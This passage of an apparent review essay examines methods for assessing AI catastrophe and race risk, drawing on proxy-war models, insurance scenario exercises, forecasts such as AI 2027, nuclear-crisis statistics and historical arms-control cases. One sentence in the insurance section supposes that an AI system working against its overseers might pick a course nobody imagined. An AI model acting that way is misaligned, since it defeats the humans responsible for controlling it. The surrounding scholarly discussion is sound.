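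A second formula covers slower effects, such as damaged trust or the testing of new weapons. It multiplies the existing rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and by a factor for the instability that smaller wars add. A factor of 1 would mean that smaller wars have no effect. Finally, they judged how AI might change each parameter, using published research, historical cases and a scale that British intelligence analysts use to match words such as "likely" to ranges of probability.

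The formula helps explain why none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars became a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that this record is awkward for their argument, but argue that the pressure to escalate may have been high and that leaders kept defusing it. The absence of a superpower war is compatible with considerable danger. If there had been forty proxy wars, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of becoming a superpower war, the chance of seeing none would still have been about 45 per cent.

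Their evidence for high pressure is more mixed. They cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, though these are evidence about warning systems more than about proxy wars. They also cite a study in which great powers' commitments to defend allies failed to prevent escalation in 41 per cent of 58 cases.

Kempkey and colleagues then ask whether AI would weaken the restraints that contained this pressure during the Cold War. Leaders then had channels for talking to each other, hours to decide, some distance from the proxies they supported and a shared understanding of the nuclear red lines. Autonomous weapons might hit a great power's forces by mistake or leave less time to respond, and fabricated video could confuse both sides. But AI might also improve early warning. They conclude that AI's effects on proxy wars are somewhat likely to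 make great-power war more probable, though the increase may be small.

They are candid that such judgements concern the direction of a change and not its size, but this weakens the conclusion more than they allow. They note that a great power which becomes more deeply involved in a proxy war may also take more care to keep its role deniable, which reduces the chance of escalation. If involvement doubled and the chance of escalation halved, their product would not change. When parameters move in opposite directions, whether their product rises or falls depends on the size of each change.

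The method works better where it prevents a hasty inference. Kempkey and colleagues treat the risk of terrorism as the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the severity of a successful attack. They argue that war zones mainly raise the chance of success, because fighters learn practical skills there that they can't get from manuals. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and there are reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn drone warfare. But the rise came before those reports, so Kempkey and colleagues do not attribute it to training in Ukraine. They also point out that the skills passed on so far do not involve AI.

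They assign no parameters to the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, because they think numbers would give false precision. Instead, they ask whether each link is plausible, whether smaller wars add anything that great-power war does not, and how bad the outcome would be. All their routes assume that smaller states or armed groups obtain highly capable AI, and they do not forecast when that might happen. They also do not estimate the risk from great-power war, so they cannot say whether the risk from smaller wars is within a factor of ten of it. They conclude only that researchers should stop assuming that the gap is large. Disentangling research can reasonably deliver this kind of finding about what to study next.

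### Joining stories to insurance

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why risk modeling needs both scenarios and numbers. Without a scenario, people tend to quantify whatever they have data on, whether or not it matters causally, which is Dafoe's lamplight problem. They also need numbers to say which risk deserves the most money or where a regulator should set a limit.

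Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose an institution that would do both. They contrast advanced AI with the regulation of medicines, which Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has written about. A drug regulator worried about liver damage knows what it looks like and needs only its probability. Analysts of advanced AI cannot even list the events whose probabilities they might need. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that no one has imagined. The purpose of speculation is to imagine catastrophes in the third group before they happen.

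Their model is an exercise that American insurers already carry out. In 2024 the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had gone off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, spreading radioactive caesium. The request specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods under the plume. No such attack has happened, but insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

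Carpenter and colleagues would turn this into a repeated procedure for AI:

1. An agency writes one detailed story of a catastrophe, setting out who does what, in which order and where.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how probable the event is and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also follow real incidents and revise their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the figures into an overall estimate of the risk.
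5. It publishes the story and the figures.
6. It writes a new story, and the cycle begins again.

A useful story also contains a turning point, where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. If the AI's developer monitored for such requests and alerted the security services, those services could check laboratories before the attack. A story can therefore suggest a precaution even if nobody trusts estimates of its probability.

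If underwriters expect an event once in 200 years and put its cost at $50 billion, it adds $250 million to the expected annual loss. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who does not speculate and would notice such a risk only some of the time. If the chance of noticing it were 20 per cent, the analyst's estimate would be $200 million too low on average.

This result is weaker evidence for speculation than it appears, because the model takes the underwriters' figures as the standard and measures the other analyst's error against them. When Carpenter and colleagues add mistakes by the underwriters, they first assume that overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Under those assumptions, speculation is almost certain to help. The Atlanta exercise does not supply the missing evidence that speculation helps, since its questions to insurers were mainly about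 losses. Insurers can estimate losses from the buildings and workers they cover, but the probability of an unprecedented attack is much harder to estimate.

Carpenter and colleagues consider the risk that overly anxious underwriters will inflate their estimates, which could push the total past the point at which a regulator would delay or prohibit AI. Their main safeguard is to separate the storytellers from the underwriters, who can then read a frightening story sceptically and give it a very low probability. They also warn that a regulator should not impose the harshest rules just because an exercise ended with the world's destruction. Separation should help underwriters resist being swayed by a vivid story, but it gives them nothing against which to calibrate their estimates. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements without some prior data.

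Jackson and colleagues identify another weakness that a detailed scenario can hide. Most current risk models are built on the assumption that their parameters are independent, and modellers rarely justify this. Suppose an attack requires two steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that both succeed is 1 per cent. If both depend on the same AI system, so that they succeed or fail together, it is 10 per cent. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be connected in this way.

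Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that malicious people could learn from published stories, and that an AI system working against its overseers might choose a course nobody had imagined. They suggest keeping some speculation secret. But Narayanan and Kapoor ask that any policy limiting freedom rest on reasons citizens can examine, and a government that acted on a secret scenario could not give such reasons.

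### A scenario with dates

Nobody will soon be able to check the estimates in most catastrophe scenarios. AI 2027, which Carpenter and colleagues mention among earlier attempts to anticipate the effects of AI, is a partial exception. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025. It tells the story of a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research while China tries to catch up, and it splits into two endings. Its episodes are dated, so readers can compare them with what happens.

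The authors graded their own early predictions in 2026. Even a good grade would leave much unproved. Authors who grade their own work decide which sentences count as predictions and whether a vague one has come true. The grade also needs a comparison, since someone who extended the trends of 2024 might have done as well without any story about a race. The predictions that fall due first concern matters such as what AI systems can do and how much companies spend on them. Predictions about how governments would behave near the decisive stage fall due later, and the authors could be right about the technology but wrong about governments.

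Readers can also judge a scenario too harshly. If a story contains twenty dated claims, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is only about 1 per cent. About sixteen should come true, so four failures would not show poor judgement. A fairer test would give each claim a stated probability, have outsiders score the claims under rules fixed in advance, and compare the result with a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

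## The case for many methods, and the precedent of nuclear war

Political scientists who study revolutions or nuclear war have long had few or no cases to work with. Well before the dispute over AI, some of them objected to a discipline that puts causal identification first.

### What an experiment in Sweden would teach

Huber wrote in The Monkey Cage that enthusiasm for causal identification could mislead, partly by narrowing the questions people ask. Nobody can randomly assign democracy, economic growth or inequality, and each of these also affects the others. He accepted that only better identification will help once a topic's theories are well developed and ordinary regression can add nothing more, but he suspected that fewer topics had reached that stage than his colleagues imagined. Before then, a new theory or a simple scatter plot can show later researchers which experiment is worth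 running.

He also worried about the neglect of theory, and gave a hypothetical example. Suppose an accident in Sweden randomly assigned the number of representatives each district elects in local elections, and every district ended up with the same number of parties. Leading theories predict this result, because they hold that larger districts produce more parties only where society is divided into groups that want their own parties, and Sweden is unusually homogeneous. The result therefore reveals little about divided countries, but a researcher who ignored theory might conclude from it that district size has no effect on party systems. A researcher who started from theory would have looked for a different place to run the study.

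Huber pointed out that cross-country regressions had first revealed this pattern, although they could not establish causation. He thought one excellent regression paper would teach him more about party systems than the perfect Swedish experiment, though he called this a matter of taste.

### Theory where there are no cases

Mearsheimer and Walt (2013), in *Leaving Theory Behind*, made a broader complaint about international relations research. They define a theory as a simplified picture of reality that includes a causal story, and they describe three ways to check one. Researchers can examine its logic, test whether the supposed cause and effect vary together, or use process tracing, which means looking inside a case for the evidence that each causal step should have left. Mearsheimer and Walt thought too many of their colleagues relied on the second check alone, running regressions on ready-made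 datasets with only a sketchy idea of why one variable should affect another.

Weak theory also makes statistical results less reliable. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied what makes a state's threat to defend an ally succeed, but their results varied between statistical models. James Fearon reinterpreted their data using a simple bargaining model, in which states consider the balance of power and interests before a crisis and enter one only when they are fairly confident. The recorded crises are therefore a selected group, and the results became more consistent once Fearon accounted for this.

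Mearsheimer and Walt also discuss events that have never happened, such as nuclear war, for which standard statistical methods do not work. Where past data exist, predicting from them requires assuming that the future will resemble the past, and they argue that scholars need a theory to judge when that assumption is safe. Theory is most valuable in new situations. Nuclear weapons created strategic problems in 1945 that had few precedents, and scholars responded by inventing deterrence theory.

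This is a good argument for having a theory of an AI race, but it gives little help in choosing one. Without cases, researchers cannot use covariation or process tracing. They can only check a theory's logic, and rival theories can all pass that check. Mearsheimer and Walt say that a weak theory is better than none, but they warn against applying a familiar theory to a situation it does not fit. Someone who treats advanced AI as a new kind of nuclear weapon could be making that mistake.

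The complaint has outlasted the early years of the credibility revolution. *Theory before method*, which appeared online in July 2026, argues explicitly for methodological pluralism and says that the shift towards design-based inference rests on a flawed premise.

### The reply from the credibility revolution

A reader who signed himself Cyrus, very probably Samii, replied in the comments under Huber's essay that leading journals already contained plenty of work combining good identification with theory. He said the new standards had been devastating for ordinary practice, so researchers had needed time to absorb them but could now return to building theories on firmer ground. When another reader objected that many treatments are too coarse to test a theory, Cyrus granted that in such cases researchers need assumptions much like those behind an ordinary regression.

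Pepinsky calls himself a partisan of the credibility revolution, but he does not think it obliges everyone to use its research designs. To him it means distinguishing causal from non-causal claims, and avoiding causal language where no credible design exists. In his reanalysis of Malaysia's 2013 election, a district's ethnic make-up and its area (a rough indicator of how urban it was) both predicted support for the governing coalition. He did not claim that either caused that support, and he credits the credibility revolution with this restraint.

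By this standard, a forecast about AI is acceptable if its author presents it as a forecast. However, many of the claims that matter for policy are causal. Anyone who proposes mutual inspection to slow an AI race is claiming that inspection would change what states do, and they need to defend that claim however carefully they word it.

### Counterfactuals and scenarios

Political scientists have also developed rules for reasoning about events that nobody has observed. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging claims about what would have happened if the past had been different. These criteria could be applied to a claim in *What We Do, and Why it Matters* (2014) by the historian Francis Gavin. He suggests that American policy in the Cuban missile crisis might have been very different if President Kennedy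 had been forced to decide on 16 October 1962, instead of having almost two weeks to learn and adapt.

1. The claim should specify what changes and what follows. Here the change is the deadline, and the consequence is a different American policy.
2. The parts of the story should be compatible. If a newspaper leak forces Kennedy to decide at once, Moscow can read the newspaper too, and may also behave differently.
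3. The story should alter as few historical facts as possible. Moving a deadline alters less than replacing the president.
4. The reasoning should agree with well-established theory.
5. It should also agree with well-established statistical findings, such as any on how groups decide under time pressure.
6. It should have implications that someone can check elsewhere. If haste mattered in 1962, it should have left traces in other crises where leaders had little time.

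A scenario about a future AI race can meet all the criteria except the third, which it cannot meet in its original form because there is no historical record to alter. The sixth is the hardest to meet and the most useful, because it connects the scenario to evidence available now.

Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber adapted scenarios for their discipline in *God Gave Physics the Easy Problems* (2000). They argued that world politics can't be predicted in the way physics allows, because it is too open to accident and because people learn and change their behaviour. Researchers should instead separate what is practically fixed, such as the number of adults a country will have in ten years, from the forces whose direction is uncertain. They should then write several causal stories in which the uncertainties turn out differently, and list early signs that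 would distinguish them. As events unfold, they should revise the stories or drop them.

Naazneen Barma and three colleagues described a more modest use of scenarios in *"Imagine a World in Which"* (2016). They gave scenarios to young scholars to help find research questions that might matter to policy some years later. Such a scenario succeeds if it leads to a good question, even if nothing in it comes true. A scenario meant to support a policy needs a harder test, and early signs can provide one only if they differ between rival scenarios. Investment might rise in both a dangerous AI race and a peaceful competition, so rising investment would not help anyone choose between those two scenarios.

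### Two studies of nuclear crises

The study of nuclear war is the closest precedent for the study of an AI catastrophe. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, so scholars have studied confrontations in which nuclear weapons might have mattered. In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies of such confrontations that seemed to contradict each other.

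Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, asked whether the state with the larger arsenal tends to win a crisis. He treats a crisis as a contest in risk-taking. Both sides may be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but the one with more weapons expects to suffer somewhat less in a war, so it can accept a higher risk of war and hold out longer. In 20 crises from the established International Crisis Behavior dataset, he found that states with the larger arsenal were more likely to achieve their basic goals.

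In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) asked whether possessing nuclear weapons makes coercive threats more effective. They studied compellent threats, which demand that an adversary change the status quo, for instance by giving up territory, rather than deterrent threats, which demand that an adversary leave it alone. Their new dataset contained more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. They reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other states more than 30 per cent.

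Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking things and that using them has severe consequences for the state that does so. Pakistan could not seize Kashmir with a nuclear attack without killing people it regards as kin and ruining the land. It could threaten New Delhi instead, but India could reasonably doubt that Pakistan would accept an enormous international backlash to gain territory it has lived without for decades.

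Both findings could be true, since a bigger arsenal might help against another nuclear state even if nuclear weapons add little to threats in general. But each side thought the other's evidence was unsound, and their exchange on the blog shows how heavily the findings depended on coding decisions.

### How 20 crises became 52 observations

Sechser and Fuhrmann observed that the state with the larger arsenal won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises, which they compared to a coin toss. The comparison is misleading because, in the table they published, eight of the other ten crises had no winner. The state with the smaller arsenal won alone in just two, the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 and the war in Angola. Kroenig (2013) made the same point in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, using his own figures, in which states with nuclear superiority achieved their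 goals 53 per cent of the time and states without it 15 per cent.

Still, there are so few crises that one judgement can decide whether the result meets the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The superior side won 9 of the 11 crises that remain after excluding those without a winner and Suez in 1956, for which the table lists both the United States and the Soviet Union as winners. If arsenals made no difference and each crisis were an independent coin toss, a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would occur about 6.5 per cent of the time. Kroenig counts the Sino-Soviet border war of 1969 as a Soviet victory, though the dataset's creators called it a stalemate. With his coding, the superior side won 10 of 12, and the probability falls to 3.9 per cent.

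Kroenig's main analysis used 52 observations because he divided each of 20 crises into pairs of states and recorded each state's result separately. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, objected that an American victory and a Soviet defeat in the Cuban missile crisis are the same event. Treating the 52 related observations as independent would make an estimate look about 1.6 times as precise as 20 crises allow. Kroenig used a standard correction for related observations, but Sechser and Fuhrmann found errors in the variable behind it. When they fixed these errors, his main results were weaker but still held. Kroenig defended his unit of analysis as normal practice, since both states in a crisis can achieve their goals, or both can fail.

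The treatment of alliances made a larger difference. In the Berlin Wall crisis, the Soviet Union prevailed over the United States, Britain and France. It had fewer weapons than the United States, which seems to count against Kroenig's theory, but more than Britain or France. By pairing the Soviet Union with each of those two countries, Kroenig obtained four observations that supported his theory. Sechser and Fuhrmann argued that Soviet leaders knew the American arsenal also protected Britain and France. When they included allied weapons, the effect of nuclear superiority disappeared.

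Kroenig replied that pooling allied weapons makes no sense for Suez, where Washington pressed Britain and France to withdraw. He had also removed every state with a nuclear-armed protector from the analysis, and his result held. Both objections are reasonable. Whether an ally's weapons count depends on the crisis, so someone who knows the history has to decide.

Kroenig (2013) in turn criticized the dataset of threats. Some results based on it implied that states with weaker conventional forces make more successful threats, which he found so implausible that he blamed the coding. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that researchers should judge data by how they were collected and not reject them for producing surprising results. They also noted that weak states have good reasons to resist bullying, such as protecting their reputation. Kroenig pointed out that this does not explain why weak states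 would be better at making threats.

Part of the answer may lie in disputes that never became public threats. Suppose a nuclear state has 100 disputes. In 80 of them the other side expects a threat and quietly gives way before it is made. The remaining 20 lead to open threats against determined opponents, and 4 succeed. A state without nuclear weapons also has 100 disputes, but only 20 opponents give way early, and 24 of its 80 open threats succeed. A dataset of open threats would show success rates of 20 per cent for the nuclear state and 30 per cent for the other, much like the real figures. Yet the nuclear state got its way in 84 disputes and the other in 44.

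These numbers are invented, and Sechser and Fuhrmann report that their finding holds after they account for possible selection effects. But Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that the whole debate has been misleading because it does not deal properly with selection. They separate crises that a state could have avoided from threats that take the target by surprise. In avoidable crises, they expect the states that remain to be well matched, so nobody can predict the winner beforehand and the outcome depends on the signals each side sends during the crisis.

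### Gavin's objection and the joint reply

Gavin argued that neither study could explain, or even properly describe, the most dangerous nuclear confrontation in history, the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1958 to 1962. Kroenig's list divides it into three crises, over Khrushchev's Berlin deadline, the Berlin Wall and the missiles in Cuba. The published table records them as a stalemate, a Soviet victory and an American victory, respectively. The United States had the larger arsenal throughout, so superiority alone cannot explain the different outcomes. A statistical theory need not explain every case, but failing to explain the case people most need to understand would be a serious limitation.

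For the same reason, Gavin cared less about the average effect of nuclear weapons than about the outliers. He was not reassured by results that included confrontations over places like Haiti, where nuclear weapons may have played no part. He also noted that datasets leave out crises that never began because nuclear weapons deterred them. He thought officials most want to know why nobody has used these weapons since 1945 and how to keep it that way. He wrote that scholars rarely study this, partly because the outcome has never varied.

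Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Sechser put aside the disagreement between their two studies and replied together in *The Case for Using Statistics to Study Nuclear Security* (2014). Gavin quotes them as saying that qualitative methods are "particularly ill equipped for assessing causality" and not always easy for outsiders to check. He responded that all three had used case studies in earlier work to show how their theories operated. Kroenig had offered a different defence in 2013, writing that nobody can randomly assign nuclear superiority, but some questions are important enough that the best available answer is worth having.

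The ease of rerunning an analysis favours the statisticians, as the 2013 exchange shows. Sechser and Fuhrmann could find a faulty variable in Kroenig's data, correct it and report what changed, and they could do the same with alliances. A historian's judgement about what Khrushchev intended is harder to rerun, although other historians can return to the archives and dispute it. Gavin's best answer is that the statistics depend on such judgements anyway, since someone has to read the history before coding a crisis as a victory. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) offers a further reason for the conflicting results, arguing that nuclear crises follow several logics, so findings change with the cases and methods a researcher chooses.

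Pluralists would respond by using both kinds of evidence. *When Multi-Method Research Subverts Methodological Pluralism*, which questions the fashion for combining methods within one study, quotes the usual argument for doing so, that agreement between methods with truly different weaknesses deserves more confidence than either result alone. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and each of two methods produces a result three times as probable under the first as under the second. If the results are independent, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 90 per cent. If both results rest on the same reading of the same crisis, the second adds nothing and the probability is 75 per cent. Similarly, a scenario, a mathematical model and a panel of experts could agree about an AI race merely because they all assume that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world.

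### What AI researchers have to do without

Nuclear scholars could count warheads, study about 20 crises with a documented course and outcome, and draw on archives from several countries, yet they still disagree about whether superiority helps a state prevail. Researchers who study a race to transformative AI have no such crises to examine and no agreed equivalent of the warhead count, and more careful coding of data cannot supply either. A lead in AI could mean better models, more computing power or faster adoption by the armed forces, and nobody knows which would matter most in a confrontation.

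The nuclear case also gives mixed support to those who would rely on theory until data are available. Deterrence theory gave governments a way to think about a weapon with almost no record of use. But Gavin reports that Robert Jervis, a leading scholar of nuclear strategy, was puzzled that American officials pursued strategies and deployments that seemed to disregard scholars' basic insights. Jervis wondered whether the scholars had been prescribing when they thought they were describing. A theory of how two sensible governments would behave in an AI race could be wrong in the same way, and no one could check it against actual deployments until such a race was under way.

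## Whether past technology races tell us anything about an AI race

Case studies of past technologies give the two camps some common ground. They provide archives, dates and named officials for empiricists to study, and their subject resembles the race for a decisive technology that concerns defenders of forward-looking research. Much of this work is about nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

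One well-documented case can show that something is possible or refute a universal claim. If one pair of rivals let each other's inspectors in, for example, it is false that rivals never do. A researcher can also trace how one decision led to another if officials recorded their reasons. But a researcher cannot tell from one case how often something happens, and a government that asks how dangerous an AI race would be is partly asking about frequency.

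### The plan to give up the bomb

At the start of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its State Department began designing a way to give them up. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They proposed that an international authority own the raw materials for bombs and do all the dangerous nuclear work itself, because they did not trust inspections alone. Its plants would be spread among several countries so that no state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in the last stage.

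According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations largely because Congress found him acceptable. Baruch changed the plan to end the Security Council veto on atomic matters, promise violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and make a survey of Soviet resources the first step. The Soviet Union replied with its own plan, under which states would keep the veto and destroy all atomic weapons within three months. In December 1946 the Baruch Plan won ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

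Zaidi and Dafoe's first lesson is that radical proposals for international control can get a serious hearing. The United States officially proposed to give up the atomic bomb while it was the only country that had it. This shows that a government can propose international control, but not that governments can achieve it. By the middle of 1946, the American administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes, and the Soviet Union had similar motives.

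The records are more useful for understanding why the bargaining was so hard. A handover has to proceed in stages, and each stage favours one side. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the United States didn't know about its scientific progress and its uranium. The plan asked it to disclose both before the United States gave up its bombs. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to strike. An AI agreement could run into the same difficulty if inspectors who check that a laboratory is not training a forbidden model also learn how it trains its permitted ones.

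Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan's failure was overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin was committed to building a Soviet bomb, many American officials wanted to keep theirs, and the two countries were already in dispute over Europe and Iran. If any one of these causes was enough to defeat the plan, removing the other two would not have saved it. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the failure which cause would matter most for AI.

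This helps explain why people have drawn such different lessons from the Baruch Plan. After the Moscow arms agreements of 1972, the foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* recommended the history as preparation for the next round of talks with the Soviet Union. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz summarises, conclude that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. *Cold War to Code War*, from the campaign group ControlAI, blames states' reluctance to give up sovereignty and calls for AI agreements that make it easier to do so. The blogger Signore Galilei, in *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), suspects that partial, targeted enforcement is more feasible than a single powerful monopoly, but is unsure which lessons matter most. All these readings fit the record, and the outcome alone does not show which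 is right.

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the whole period is a single observation. They advise readers to learn less from its outcome than from the many decisions along the way, for example by studying how officials formed beliefs and responded to information. This is sensible, but historians have written much more about the decisions of the United States, which proposed the plan, than about those of the Soviet Union, which blocked it.

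### Racing against a rival that had dropped out

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl draw a different warning from nuclear history. They argue that American experts twice rushed to build a weapon because they wrongly believed an enemy was doing the same.

Most of the scientists who pressed for an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. But Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years and the war effort needed the materials and workers. The Americans did not know this, and Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to go ahead given what they knew. Late in 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg captured papers showing that the German project was far from producing a weapon. The physicist Joseph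 Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

This case shows that a race does not always stop when the rival drops out. It is weaker evidence that races have a momentum of their own, because the United States was still at war with Japan and had another use for the bomb. To isolate the effect of momentum, a researcher would need to know what American officials would have done with no enemy left to fight.

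The second sprint came in the late 1950s, when leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Army and Navy disagreed but had little influence. A 1961 intelligence estimate then put the Soviet total at four missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones. Belfield and Ruhl argue that better intelligence could have delayed the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. They think such mistakes may be especially likely with AI because software is harder to verify than missiles. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warned that a state could fake an advance in AI and lead others to spend heavily on a capability that may be unachievable.

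Others dispute the idea that American fears drove the Cold War arms race. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who examined the record in the 1970s and concluded that the United States had not started the race. An article in War on the Rocks recommends Cold War studies prompted by doubts about the action-reaction model, in which each side arms because the other has done so. If states armed mainly for domestic reasons, better intelligence about the rival would have changed less than Belfield and Ruhl suggest.

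Belfield and Ruhl also chose their cases because the fears turned out to be mistaken. Between the two sprints, American officials made the opposite error and underestimated their rival. Zaidi and Dafoe report that many were so confident of their atomic lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, compared the industrial gap between the two countries to the gap between an automobile and an oxcart. The Soviet test a year later surprised most American military planners. Because these episodes include errors in both directions, an official cannot use them to judge whether today's estimate of a rival's AI is too high or too low.

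### Whether it matters who is first

People who talk of a race usually assume that the winner gains a great deal by being first. Jeffrey Ding questions this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which keep improving and have uses throughout the economy. Ding argues that long-run economic leadership goes to the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy, even if others invented it. This spread takes decades and depends on training many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, Wellisz (2024) contrasts Ding's account with the theory that countries rise by dominating a few leading industries.

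In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but it was the United States that overtook Britain. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools through American factories. According to a review quoted by Princeton University Press, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles. A century later, Japan dominated consumer electronics and other key sectors but never overtook the United States. Ding argues that this was because computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy.

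Japan is a good single case for testing whether dominating the leading industries is enough to make a country the world's economic leader, because Japan dominated them and did not become the leader. It is harder to show that slow diffusion held Japan back. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on Ding's book, contains several objections. One contributor, David Kang, proposes that Japan's smaller population and its failure to carry out economic reforms held it back. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its income per head reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output 71 per cent. This answers the point about population better than the one about reform.

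Ding's theory implies that countries should worry less about reaching the frontier of AI first and more about putting it to use. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to train the people this requires, though he acknowledges that forecasting technology is speculative. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory explains the past but offers little help with the future without a way to identify general-purpose technologies in advance. He adds that few politicians have an incentive to act on changes that take decades to appear.

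Ding's theory is about national productivity, so even if it is right, it does not show whether governments in a race would cut safety work. It could still matter to that question, because leaders would have less reason to take risks if they believed that coming second would do them little harm. But leaders can act on false beliefs, as American officials did in the late 1950s when they responded to a missile gap that did not exist. A correct theory of diffusion would do little to restrain leaders who were convinced that being first was decisive.

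### Control that lasted

The Baruch Plan and the missile gap are both stories of failure, so researchers also need a case in which control worked. One is the system of nuclear controls that grew out of the Baruch Plan's defeat. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted the agency's inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today.

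The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at the height of the Cold War, which shows that rivals can cooperate to limit a military technology. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think this became possible once each superpower could devastate the other, because both then benefited from preventing others from getting nuclear weapons. They infer that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make competition over AI stable.

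The treaty is a weaker precedent for slowing a race between the leaders. It mainly restrained countries that were not in the race, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. The small number of nuclear states is also a poor measure of the treaty's effect, because many members had an ally's nuclear protection or little interest in a bomb and might have gone without one anyway.

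Ding has studied a smaller arrangement between the leaders themselves, the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, through which the United States shared complex safety and security technologies with Russia from 1994 to 2007. He found that sharing such technologies takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. The exchange shows that former enemies can work together on the safety of their nuclear weapons. But it began after the Cold War, so it does not show that they would have done so during a race.

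Many proposals for governing AI use the IAEA as a model, but many critics think the model does not fit. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy involves well-defined techniques and specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. Software is much easier to copy and hide. Some researchers would therefore monitor the advanced chips used to train AI, which come from a concentrated supply chain. A 2023 study by Baker, reviewed by Hatz, argues that this could reduce the verification problem to a level that nuclear negotiators have handled successfully. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips but acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of a trained model could undermine the controls.

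### What a count of past races would show

Suppose a researcher used such histories as data on five past technology races and found that competitors had cut safety in four of them. The researcher wants to estimate θ, the share of all such races in which this happens. If every value of θ between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, its probability density after the five cases is proportional to θ⁴(1 − θ). This distribution has a mean of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 0.71, and its middle 95 per cent runs from about 0.36 to 0.96. The researcher could be fairly confident that such cuts are not rare, but could not tell whether they happen in a minority of races or in nearly all of them.

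This calculation assumes that the five races are independent. If the four in which competitors cut safety all took place during the Cold War and had a common cause, they might count as a single observation. The researcher would then have one such race out of two, which gives a mean of 0.5 and an interval from 0.09 to 0.91, and would have learned very little.

Choosing cases because of how they turned out, known as selection on the outcome, can do even more damage. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes examined the belief that repressing trade unions helps poor countries grow. The belief seemed plausible to people who looked only at successful economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, but the relationship largely disappeared when she looked at a broader set of developing countries.

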